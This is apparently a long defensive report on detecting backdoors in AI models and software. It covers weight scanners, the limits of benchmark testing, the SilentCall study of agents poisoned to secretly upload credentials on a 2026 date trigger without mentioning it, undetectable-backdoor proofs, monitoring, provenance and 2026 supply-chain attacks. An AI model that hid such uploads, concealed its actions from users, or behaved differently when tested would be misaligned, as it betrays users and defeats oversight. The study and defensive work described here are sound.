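| Method | Models tested | Triggers it suits | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis, in TrojAI | Many sizes, with the best results on small models | Any that leave a statistical trace | The weights, and ideally a set of similar models |
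| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | Fixed phrases that the model has memorised | The weights and a way to read the model's attention |
| Activation matching | 7 to 9 billion weights | Themes and situations | The weights, a clean and closely related model, and computing time for training |
| Kumar's comparison | 360 million weights | Any, if the defender already has examples | The models before and after fine-tuning, and prompts known to contain the trigger |

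Many organisations run models with 70 billion weights or more, which is much larger than any model the last three methods were tested on. None of the four methods works on a model that the defender can reach only through another company's online service, so customers of such a service have to rely on the provider's checks.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 downloaded models contain a back door, and a scanner misses 12% of back doors triggered by a fixed phrase, as Microsoft's did, but never raises a false alarm. If all 100 back doors are of that kind, the scanner will pass 12 of them along with the 900 clean models, so about 1.3% of the models that pass will have a back door. If half of the back doors have triggers the scanner cannot find, it will pass 56 of them, and the share will rise to about 6%. The scan is still worth doing, but 50 of those 56 back doors are of a kind it cannot detect.

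Nobody knows what share of real back doors a given scanner can find, because researchers planted nearly all the known examples themselves. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, no practical test could find certain back doors. A clean scan can reasonably rule out a careless attack with a memorable trigger phrase, but it cannot show that the weights are safe. A scan's record should include the exact model file, the hardware, the compiler and the numerical precision, because the result may not hold if any of these changes.

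## Why simulation accuracy cannot clear a compromised system

A defender who cannot clear a model by scanning its weights might try testing the whole system instead, and trust it if it does well. Suppose its simulation accuracy is 98%, the same as before anyone suspected a break-in. There are four separate reasons why that figure does not show the system is clean:

- The tests may not contain the trigger.
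- The system may behave differently under test.
- The machine that runs the tests or reports the score may be compromised.
- An attacker who only wants to steal data does not need to change any of the system's answers.

A system can behave differently in a test if anything distinguishes the test from real use, such as an old date, an invented user or a tool that returns canned replies. This may be deliberate, as with malware that looks for signs of a test environment, or an accident of the test's design. Either way, the score measures only how the system behaves in tests.

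### What a high score adds to the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a suspicion. Let C mean that the system is compromised and S mean that it reaches the required score. Then:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is compromised, and that clean and compromised systems each have a 90% chance of reaching the passing score. After a pass, the probability that the system is compromised is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), which is still 10%. The same is true of any other pass rate, as long as both kinds of system share it. A harder or longer test helps only if compromised systems are more likely than clean ones to fail it.

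The next table keeps the 10% starting suspicion and the 90% pass rate for clean systems, and varies only the pass rate for compromised ones:

| Chance that a compromised system passes | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 45% | 5.3% | 38% |
| 9% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 52% |

Even in the last row, a failure raises the probability that the system is compromised only to about half, because clean systems also fail this test one time in ten. A failure that clean systems almost never produce, such as sending a password to an unknown address, would be much stronger evidence.

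Ordinary accuracy tests are probably close to the top row. Someone who publishes a model with a back door can first run the public benchmarks and discard any version that scores badly.

### What ten thousand passes can show

Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If it fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than that. The tester can get the same answer quickly by dividing 3 by the number of tests.

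Even this bound allows up to 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. It also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Medical researchers use the same calculation when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not prove the drug harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

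An attacker can choose a trigger that rarely occurs in ordinary use. If it appears in one real request in ten million, 10,000 tests drawn from real traffic have a 0.1% chance of including it. The tester would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance. If the attacker has not used the trigger yet, it may not be in the recorded traffic, so replaying years of old requests might not reveal it.

Random inputs are no better. Ten thousand random tests of 1,000 tokens each would contain about ten million five-token sequences, out of the 3.4 × 10²² possible with a 32,000-token vocabulary. The chance that they include a particular five-token trigger is roughly one in 3.4 quadrillion. A defender with the weights can search more cleverly, as Microsoft's scanner does, but an ordinary accuracy test doesn't search for triggers.

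Even a simple trigger can be missing from the tests. If a back door activates in 2026, requests recorded in 2025 won't activate it unless the tester changes the dates.

### An agent that stole credentials without losing accuracy

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues used a date trigger of this kind in *SilentCall*, published in September 2026. They trained two of Alibaba's open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, to do software tasks by running commands. They used two copies of each training conversation. In the clean copy, the system date was before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the date was in 2026, and the model also ran a command that uploaded the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access tokens, to an attacker's storage space.

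The model's reply to the user was identical in both copies and never mentioned the upload, so the model learned not to mention it. The original model, shown the same upload in a conversation, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

The team made three poisoned versions of each model, which differed in whether and how reinforcement learning (training by reward) followed the basic training. They also trained one version on only the clean conversations. The results for the larger model were:

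| Version of the 8-billion-weight model | Average over 18 benchmarks | Ran the command the user wanted | Ran the upload before 2026 | Ran the upload in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.5 | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean training only | 56.0 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, basic training | 55.4 | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Poisoned, restrained reinforcement learning | 56.1 | 89.0% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
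| Poisoned, unrestrained reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 89.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

All three poisoned versions stayed within a point of the original model's benchmark average. They were also slightly better at the user's task than the version with clean training. Across both model sizes, the hidden upload ran on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026.

A drop in score could have been just as misleading. The poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about six points below the original, which might have looked suspicious. But the version trained on clean data scored slightly lower still, so the training itself had caused the drop.

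Scores on some individual benchmarks did differ. On a test of social bias, the larger poisoned models scored about 85 to 86, compared with 92 for the cleanly trained version. The poisoning might have caused this gap, but Pallakonda and colleagues had only one clean version of each size to compare and could not rule out chance. On a test of truthfulness, the poisoned and clean versions scored almost the same.

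The poisoned models also ran the upload on a few ordinary requests. At the rates in the table, a tester who sent 10,000 requests dated before 2026 and recorded every command would have seen about 30 to 60 uploads. A test that graded only the final answers would have missed them. When the back door activated in 2026, the upload took the user's passwords, but the model still ran the command the user wanted at least 95% of the time.

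### The checks that caught SilentCall

Three checks detected the back door, and each needs something different from the defender:

- **Monitoring tool calls.** A small classifier screens each command before it runs, and a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies the commands that look dangerous. This needs no access to the model's weights.
- **Sampling at high temperature.** Temperature is a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models ran the upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the models with clean training never did. This needs the weights and a way to recognise a malicious command.
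- **Comparing changes in the weights.** The poisoned training moved the weights further from the original model than the clean training did. By the researchers' measure, the largest change was about 1.5 times as great in the larger model and 2.2 times in the smaller one. This needs the original model and enough knowledge of the training method to repeat it without the poison.

The classifier took about four milliseconds per command and flagged every upload, but it also flagged 16% of legitimate commands. Adding the language model cut the false-positive rate to 1.73%, and the two together still caught every upload. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day. A smaller language model let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

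The monitor's perfect detection rate comes from a test on 10,007 commands in which every malicious command had the same payload and only the conversation around it changed. The classifier had never seen this payload in training, which is encouraging, but the test does not show how many other kinds of theft the monitor would catch. Pallakonda and colleagues mention an earlier attack that got past two existing guard programs by disguising stolen data as ordinary retrieval requests.

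### How fast16 falsified engineering simulations

A compromised machine can also give false results for a sound program. The clearest known example is fast16, malware from 2005 that altered engineering simulations. It involved no AI, and nobody has publicly confirmed a victim. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published the first public description of it, *fast16*, in April 2026.

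The name fast16 had appeared in 2017 in a leaked tool from the US National Security Agency, which listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 included an instruction to carry on. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal later that year. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until years later, when he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Even in 2026, only one of the scanners on VirusTotal flagged the program that installed it.

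Fast16 worked in several steps:

1. Its driver loaded when Windows started and placed itself between the disk and the programs that read from it.
2. When the computer opened a program, the driver checked for signs of a particular compiler and compared the program's code with 101 patterns.
3. If it found a match, it altered the copy of the program in memory.
4. The altered program ran normally until it reached a certain kind of calculation, and then gave false results.

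Because fast16 changed the simulation software in memory, a user who reinstalled it would have got the same false results. Checking the program file from a clean machine would probably have shown nothing wrong either, although the unfamiliar driver would still have been on the disk.

SentinelLABS suggested three programs as possible targets. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and identified another target, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. Two of fast16's three methods of tampering acted only on simulations of high explosives. They started only after a certain value in the simulation had grown to five times its starting level and the simulated material had passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec says uranium can reach this density only under the shock of an implosion, as in a nuclear weapon.

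These conditions worked as a trigger. A car crash simulation would have given correct results, and so would a small standard problem used to check the installation. The engineers could have tested the software thoroughly in this way and found no reason to distrust it.

Fast16 reduced the pressure figures gradually as the density rose, which avoided a sudden break in the graph. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1% to 5% unusual. Symantec thinks an expert might still have noticed something, because altering a single output can make it inconsistent with the others. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis by Reversemode, describes another possible clue. Once the tampering began, fast16 did not adjust its rule for altering the results as the simulation continued.

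It is less clear what the false results led the engineers to believe. According to Zero Day, the low pressure figures would have made a working design look like a failure. But when Symantec tested the tampering, the simulated material became more compressed than it should have. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just anomalies. Reversemode, writing before Symantec's analysis, guessed that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was.

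### Why neighbouring computers could agree

SentinelLABS points out that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. But fast16 could copy itself to other Windows computers on the same network through shared folders and weak administrator passwords. An engineer who doubted a result and reran the simulation on a colleague's computer could have got the same wrong answer and taken it as confirmation.

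The malware did not spread to a computer if it found any of 18 security products there. This would have helped it avoid detection, but it could also have left some computers on the network clean. Comparing results with those from a clean computer might have revealed the false ones.

Changing the version of the software might not have helped either. Fast16 had separate rules for up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and its makers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have gone back to the older version when the results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted it too. This would mean that the attackers were watching the users' work closely, but the only evidence is the order of the rules.

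Albright believes the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, though he does not exclude North Korea or Syria. He also thinks Iran was relying on computer simulations at the time, without physical tests. If so, the engineers had no physical measurements to check the false figures against.

Test programs on an AI server depend on the layers beneath them, including the operating system. A compromised operating system could leave the model's answers alone and change the score in the final report. If a model gets 8,200 of 10,000 questions right and the machine reports 9,800, running the test again on the same machine will not correct the figure.

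### Back doors that no practical test can find

Better tests can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant back doors that no practical test can detect.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

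The proof compares two ways of training a model that answers either 1 or −1:

- The honest method produces a model h.
- The attacker's method produces a model h̃ and a secret key.
- Given any input x, the key lets the attacker find a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).
- The back door is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

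An accuracy test is an efficient algorithm. If the attacker's model were noticeably less accurate than the honest one, the bank could use the test to distinguish them, and the back door would be detectable. For the back door to be undetectable, the two models must therefore score almost the same on any accuracy test the bank can feasibly run.

Goldwasser and colleagues built such back doors in two ways. One works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a check to the model that tests whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the check overrides the model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the back door.

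This construction assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The guarantee covers testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. Someone who examined the network itself might notice the signature check, though they still could not activate the back door.

The other construction hides the back door even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes:

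h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. The honest method is to pick the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and train only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead picks gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, and does everything else honestly, with the client's own data. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosines' signs and therefore the answer.

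To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems, and some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on their difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar back door for another simple network, using a different problem that is assumed to be hard.

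### How far the proof applies

The construction that hides a back door from someone with the weights covers networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and it is an open question whether the back door would survive further training. Another practical weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

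In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note another problem with the lattice-based version. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the attacker's do, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage.

Their own back door avoids this and works in networks with many layers. It lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. The first layer must use a fixed random calculation to reduce n input numbers to m, and the remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester's advantage in distinguishing the clean model from the altered one would be only about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. If the layer reduced a million numbers to 100, that advantage would be about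 1%, and accuracy could fall by at most about one percentage point.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the argument to already-trained image classifiers. Its proof shows that a model with the back door is indistinguishable from a clean model with random noise added to its weights. This is a weaker result than showing that it is indistinguishable from clean models as people normally train and publish them.

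*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a limit on back doors that a model learns only from the labels on poisoned training examples. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger during training, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training process and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training will also fail.

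Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction worked when the attacker's secret was simple, but neither did better than chance when the secret was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

This helps defenders, because much of the research on language models concerns back doors of this kind. But defenders need examples that contain the trigger, and they have none from a system that has passed all its tests. An attacker who controls the training process or writes the weights directly can also avoid the limit.

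Users can sometimes make a back door harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers, with totals wrapping round at some limit like the hours on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the most common result over many repetitions is almost certain to be correct.

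This makes the answers reliable but does not show whether the program is compromised. The proofs also apply only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a linear one, and few of the tasks people give a language model have answers like that.

### Tests that can reveal a compromise

A test is informative if a compromised system is less likely to pass it than a clean one. Testers can make a test informative by comparing independent machines, using questions with known answers and varying the conditions.

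The two machines must be independent enough that one attack is unlikely to have reached both. The second machine should be on a different network, with separate passwords and software from a separate source. Copying the suspect machine's disk to make the second one would also copy any malware on it.

Language models are difficult to compare because rounding differences can change their answers even on clean machines. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always chose the most likely token. Their own method allows for this:

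1. Both machines use the same random seed, so they add the same random noise when choosing tokens.
2. The trusted machine reads the suspect machine's answer and calculates a score z for every token that could have come next. This is the model's own score for the token plus the noise multiplied by the temperature.
3. It computes δ = z(t̂) − z(t*), where t̂ is the token with the highest score and t* is the one the suspect machine chose.
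4. It averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest machines normally produce.

If the machines agree on a token, δ is 0. Scores of 12.4 and 12.3 give a δ of 0.1, which could be a rounding difference, but scores of 12.4 and 5 give a δ of 7.4, which rounding is unlikely to explain. In the team's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly identify a model whose provider had secretly stored the weights at lower precision.

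This comparison would catch a machine that regularly alters a model's answers. But if the back door is in the weights, both machines will reproduce it and their answers will match. It can also miss rare tampering. If a machine alters one answer in 100,000, checking 1,000 answers gives only about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. Nor can the comparison detect data theft that leaves the answers unchanged.

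Questions with known answers help most when the tester stores the answers and marks the responses on another machine. The tester can also run a deliberately weakened model that scored 70% on a trusted machine. If the suspect machine reports 95% for that model, it is falsifying the score. For an engineering simulation, a known answer could be a measurement from a physical experiment. The test simulation should be run at the full scale of the real work, because a small test problem would not have triggered fast16.

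Varying the conditions can make a small test more useful than a huge one. Ten thousand requests dated 2025 would not have changed SilentCall's benchmark scores. Changing the date to 2026 would almost certainly have triggered the upload within ten requests, and a log of the commands would have recorded it. Testers can also vary the user's account, the region, the language, the available tools and the temperature.

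The number of combinations soon becomes a problem. Suppose there are six conditions with ten possible values each:

- Ten tests are enough to try every value once.
- Fewer than 120 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values.
- Covering every combination of all six takes a million tests.

If the back door activates reliably, a tester therefore needs relatively few tests to look for triggers that depend on one or two of these conditions. Finding a trigger that depends on all six takes many more, and a trigger that depends on a condition the tester did not think of will not appear in any of the million tests.

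A failure still needs an explanation, because ordinary faults can look like tampering. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A command that uploads passwords to an unknown address is much less likely to have an innocent explanation, and a single one can be enough to show the system is compromised.

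Passing the tests can never be as conclusive as failing them. If a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a back door, and varied tests would expose 90% of the back doors the defender is worried about, a pass lowers that chance to about 1.1%, assuming clean systems always pass.

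## Checking software and machines against a trusted record

Besides testing how a system behaves, a defender can compare its files with a trusted earlier record and have the hardware report which software it loaded. If an attacker changed a file after it was recorded, the comparison will reveal the change, however obscure the back door's trigger.

### What each check proves

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
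|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one that someone recorded | The recorded file may already have been malicious |
| Signature | Someone who held a certain private key signed this exact file | The key holder may be a thief |
| Provenance | A certain build service made the file from a certain version of the source code | The source code or the build may have been malicious |
| Reproducible build | The public source code really does produce this program | The source code may contain a back door, or all the builders may have used the same bad compiler |

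Hashes let defenders share evidence. If an examiner analyzes a program and finds nothing, anyone whose copy has the same SHA-256 hash can rely on that work, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. The recorded hash has to come from a source the attacker does not control.

To sign a file, a publisher combines its hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A thief with the private key can sign malware just as easily. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by replacing permanent keys with temporary ones:

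1. A build job gets a token from its build service, such as GitHub's, stating which repository it belongs to and which workflow (file of build instructions) it is following.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that repository and workflow.
4. The job signs the file, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

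According to Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, such keys are harder to lose, steal or misuse. Because the log is public, a project can also watch it for signatures the project did not make.

deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* explains that a provenance record gives the repository, the commit (the exact saved version of the source code), the workflow and the date of the log entry. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far a user can rely on such a record. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot tamper with another or reach the signing key.

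Provenance still requires trust in the build service, whereas a reproducible build lets other people check the result themselves. The developers remove differences between builds, such as those caused by timestamps and file order. Independent groups can then build the program on their own machines and compare hashes.

### How common these records are

PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024. Each one links a file to its repository, workflow and commit, and the registry checks every attestation before accepting it (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, 17% of uploads included an attestation (PyPI, 2025). More than 20% of uploads used trusted publishing, in which a build job proves its identity with a temporary token instead of a permanent one, and more than 50,000 projects had adopted it. The percentages are close, probably because projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub component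 produce attestations automatically, as Sigstore announced.

With adoption this low, a missing attestation is not suspicious in itself, but it is if the project's earlier releases all had one. The Python developer brettcannon (2026) argued that attestations, combined with a file recording a project's exact packages, would have helped against the March attack on LiteLLM, in which a thief used a stolen token to upload releases.

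Model signing applies the same idea to model repositories. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for it in April 2025. The tool lists the hash of every file in the repository and signs the list, so changing the weights, the configuration or the chat template breaks the signature. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A signature would not have exposed the malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face, because the attackers owned the account that published them and could have signed each new version themselves.

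### When attackers take over the release process

Provenance works best against attackers who never gain access to the build pipeline. On 19 October 2026, someone used a developer's GitHub account to replace files in five published releases of a command-line tool from the French cloud company OVHcloud. According to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026), the attacker built the malicious program on a workstation and never touched the source code or the build pipeline. Users who built the tool from source were safe. Anyone who required provenance from OVHcloud's pipeline would have rejected the files, because the pipeline had not built them.

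The attack on Ethersphere three weeks later was harder to detect in this way. Ethersphere makes tools for Swarm, a decentralised storage network. On 9 November, attackers used stolen credentials and the project's own release automation to publish malicious versions of bee-js, a JavaScript package, and Swarm Desktop, an application that includes bee-js. Both versions were built to steal the key to a user's cryptocurrency wallet and install a back door.

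The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the malicious version of bee-js was the latest on npm for about 75 minutes. The malicious Swarm Desktop was available for about eight and a half hours, and the application's updater could offer it to users within about ten minutes. Few people seem to have installed either. By one estimate, bee-js was downloaded about ten times. Swarm Desktop was downloaded 65 times, including some downloads by researchers.

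The compromised release of Swarm Desktop came from Ethersphere's usual automation, so a check of its origin would have passed. The project signed the clean replacement with a new certificate, which suggests that it no longer trusted the old one. An origin check would not have warned LiteLLM's users in October either, because that project's own pipeline signed the malware.

Several other attacks in 2026 produced malicious packages with valid provenance. The May campaign that reached Mistral AI's package began at TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries:

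1. One TanStack workflow ran code submitted by outsiders with the project's own privileges, and the attackers submitted malicious code to it.
2. The code tampered with a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow later reused.
3. When the release workflow loaded the cache, the malicious code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

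The provenance named the correct repository, workflow and branch. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher calling it valid Build Level 3 provenance. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2 and that a Level 3 service would have prevented one build from tampering with another's cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the published requirements rule out both the shared cache and the exposed token.

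A simpler check could also have caught the TanStack attack. Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for any package published by a failed run would have exposed them within minutes.

Level 3 would not have helped where attackers changed the source code. In July, Microsoft (2026) found that attackers had stolen a token from AsyncAPI, a set of programming tools, and used it to add unauthorised commits, which the project's genuine release workflow then built and signed. In August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript library with about 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the resulting worm spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

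The attack most closely related to AI involved dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI agents to outside tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how an attacker with access to the maintainer's account edited the release workflow on 9 September so that any change to the main branch would publish a new version. The malicious version was the latest for just under 36 minutes and ran its payload only when someone started the server.

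An independent rebuild would have distinguished some of these attacks from others:

| Attack | What the attackers changed | Provenance | Likely result of a clean rebuild from the named source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud, October | The finished files | None from the official pipeline | A different program |
| TanStack, May | The build | Valid | A different program |
| AsyncAPI, July | The source code | Valid | The same malicious program |
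| keyv, August | The source code | Valid | The same malicious program |
| dforge-mcp, September | The source code and the workflow | Valid | The same malicious program |

In the last three cases, the provenance did at least identify the commit that contained the malicious code, so an investigator would have known where to look.

Users also have to check that the provenance points to the right repository, and checking the name may not be enough. Until October 2026, npm identified a trusted repository only by its name and its owner's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name and publish the package. Researchers found more than 1,500 packages at risk, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), though it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. The researchers' test release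 had valid provenance, which named the new repository registered under the old name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, and checking that number would have revealed the switch.

SLSA now has separate requirements for source code, which call for a record of who made each change and whether anyone reviewed it. An organisation can refuse packages that lack this evidence. It can also wait a day or two before installing new releases, which would have avoided both Ethersphere releases and the malicious dforge-mcp. However, waiting also delays security fixes, and it does not help if nobody notices the malware in that time.

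### Thompson's compiler argument

Thompson's 1984 lecture, which describes the altered compiler, also explains how a compiler can pass on something that is not in its source code, starting with a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for a new line. Suppose they also want `\v` to mean a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler does not recognize `\v`, so they first write the number 11 in the compiler's source code and compile it. The new compiler recognizes `\v`, so they can replace the 11 in the source code with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source code, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

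The back door in the Unix login program survived in the same way. Thompson had to compile the compiler's altered source code only once, after which he could restore the clean source. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed the altered compiler when Thompson tried it out at Bell Labs. The computer scientist David Wheeler writes that nobody ever did. *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on Thompson's lecture, says a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the back door.

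### Wheeler's reply

Thompson's attack works if the victim has only one compiler. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), written in 2005, shows how to detect the attack with a second compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler set out the conditions under which the method works and gave the first public demonstration.

Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and the second compiler T. Let c(s, X) be the program that compiler X produces from s.

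1. Compile s with A and check that the result, c(s, A), is identical to A. If it is not, something in the build varies, and the defender has to fix that first.
2. Compile s with T to get c(s, T). This file will normally differ from A, because T has its own way of translating source code, but it should behave as a clean A would.
3. Use that new compiler to compile s again, which gives c(s, c(s, T)).
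4. Compare this result with A, bit by bit. If the two are identical, A contains nothing that its source code does not account for.

The compiler from step 2 follows the instructions in s, so in step 3 it should produce exactly the file that a clean A would produce from the same source code. Because A takes no part in steps 2 and 3, it cannot pass on a back door. If A has a back door like Thompson's, it will contain extra code that the file from step 3 lacks. Such a compiler would normally pass step 1 because it reinserts the back door each time, though a compiler that grew by one byte on each build would fail.

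Wheeler's argument depends on four assumptions:

- Neither T nor the computer used for the test has a back door that affects s in the same way as A's might. They can have other back doors, as long as these do not change the result.
- T and A interpret the language used in s in the same way.
- The defender uses the same settings and other inputs each time.
- The compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.

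The first assumption matters most, because nobody can prove it for an ordinary compiler. To make it more plausible, Wheeler suggests choosing a T that shares no history with A, runs on a different kind of computer, and preferably was written before A existed. The defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, so that an attacker would need to have corrupted all of them in compatible ways. Wheeler compares the result to a legal proof, which can be made as strong as the case requires but never mathematically certain.

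Wheeler tested the method on a small compiler called tcc, using the much larger gcc as T. The files did not match at first, although nobody had tampered with tcc. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers. The other was that tcc stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and filled the last two with whatever was already in memory. Once Wheeler had fixed both problems, the files were identical. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove a back door exists.

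Even after a match, the compiler's source code may contain a back door, but a reviewer can now hope to find it by reading the code. Once a compiler has passed the test, a defender can use it to rebuild other software, including the deep learning compilers that can add back doors to models. The test needs the compiler's source code, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed-source parts of NVIDIA's GPU software. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation with access to the source code could run the test and publish the resulting hashes.

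### Why a training run cannot be repeated exactly

A reproducible build of a model would mean training it again from the same data and code and getting identical weights. This is usually impractical for a large model, even if the developer publishes everything.

The main difficulty is rounding, which makes a total depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. GPUs split each sum among thousands of small tasks, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The order also changes with the number of GPUs, the type of chip and the software version. A long training run may lose machines to faults and continue on different ones.

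Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a tiny difference between two runs can grow. If two runs differ by one part in ten million and each step increases the difference by 0.01%, then after 100,000 steps the difference will be about 22,000 times larger, or roughly 0.2%. The two models may be equally good, but their hashes will be completely different.

Developers can force GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which makes them somewhat slower. This can make a small training run repeatable on identical hardware and software. To repeat a training run for one of the largest models, an independent group would also need thousands of the same chips for weeks or months.

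A more practical approach is to save the weights at intervals during training, along with a signed record of the data and settings used between them. An auditor can then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences, and an attacker might hide a change within that allowance. A check of 10 stretches out of 1,000 would also have only a 1% chance of including a single tampered stretch. Anyone verifying a model's provenance therefore has to rely more on the developer's honesty than they would for a program with a reproducible build.

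### How measured boot records what a machine loaded

Measured boot records each layer of software as a machine starts, to show what the machine is actually running. Checking files before installation does not show this. Arbaugh and Farber's design, described earlier, checks each layer and stops a bad one from starting, whereas measured boot lets the machine start and leaves someone else to judge the record.

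The record is kept in a trusted platform module (TPM), usually a small security chip on the motherboard. The TPM contains registers that reset when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the early stages of startup. It can only give the chip a measurement, which is the hash of the next piece of software, and the chip then calculates:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

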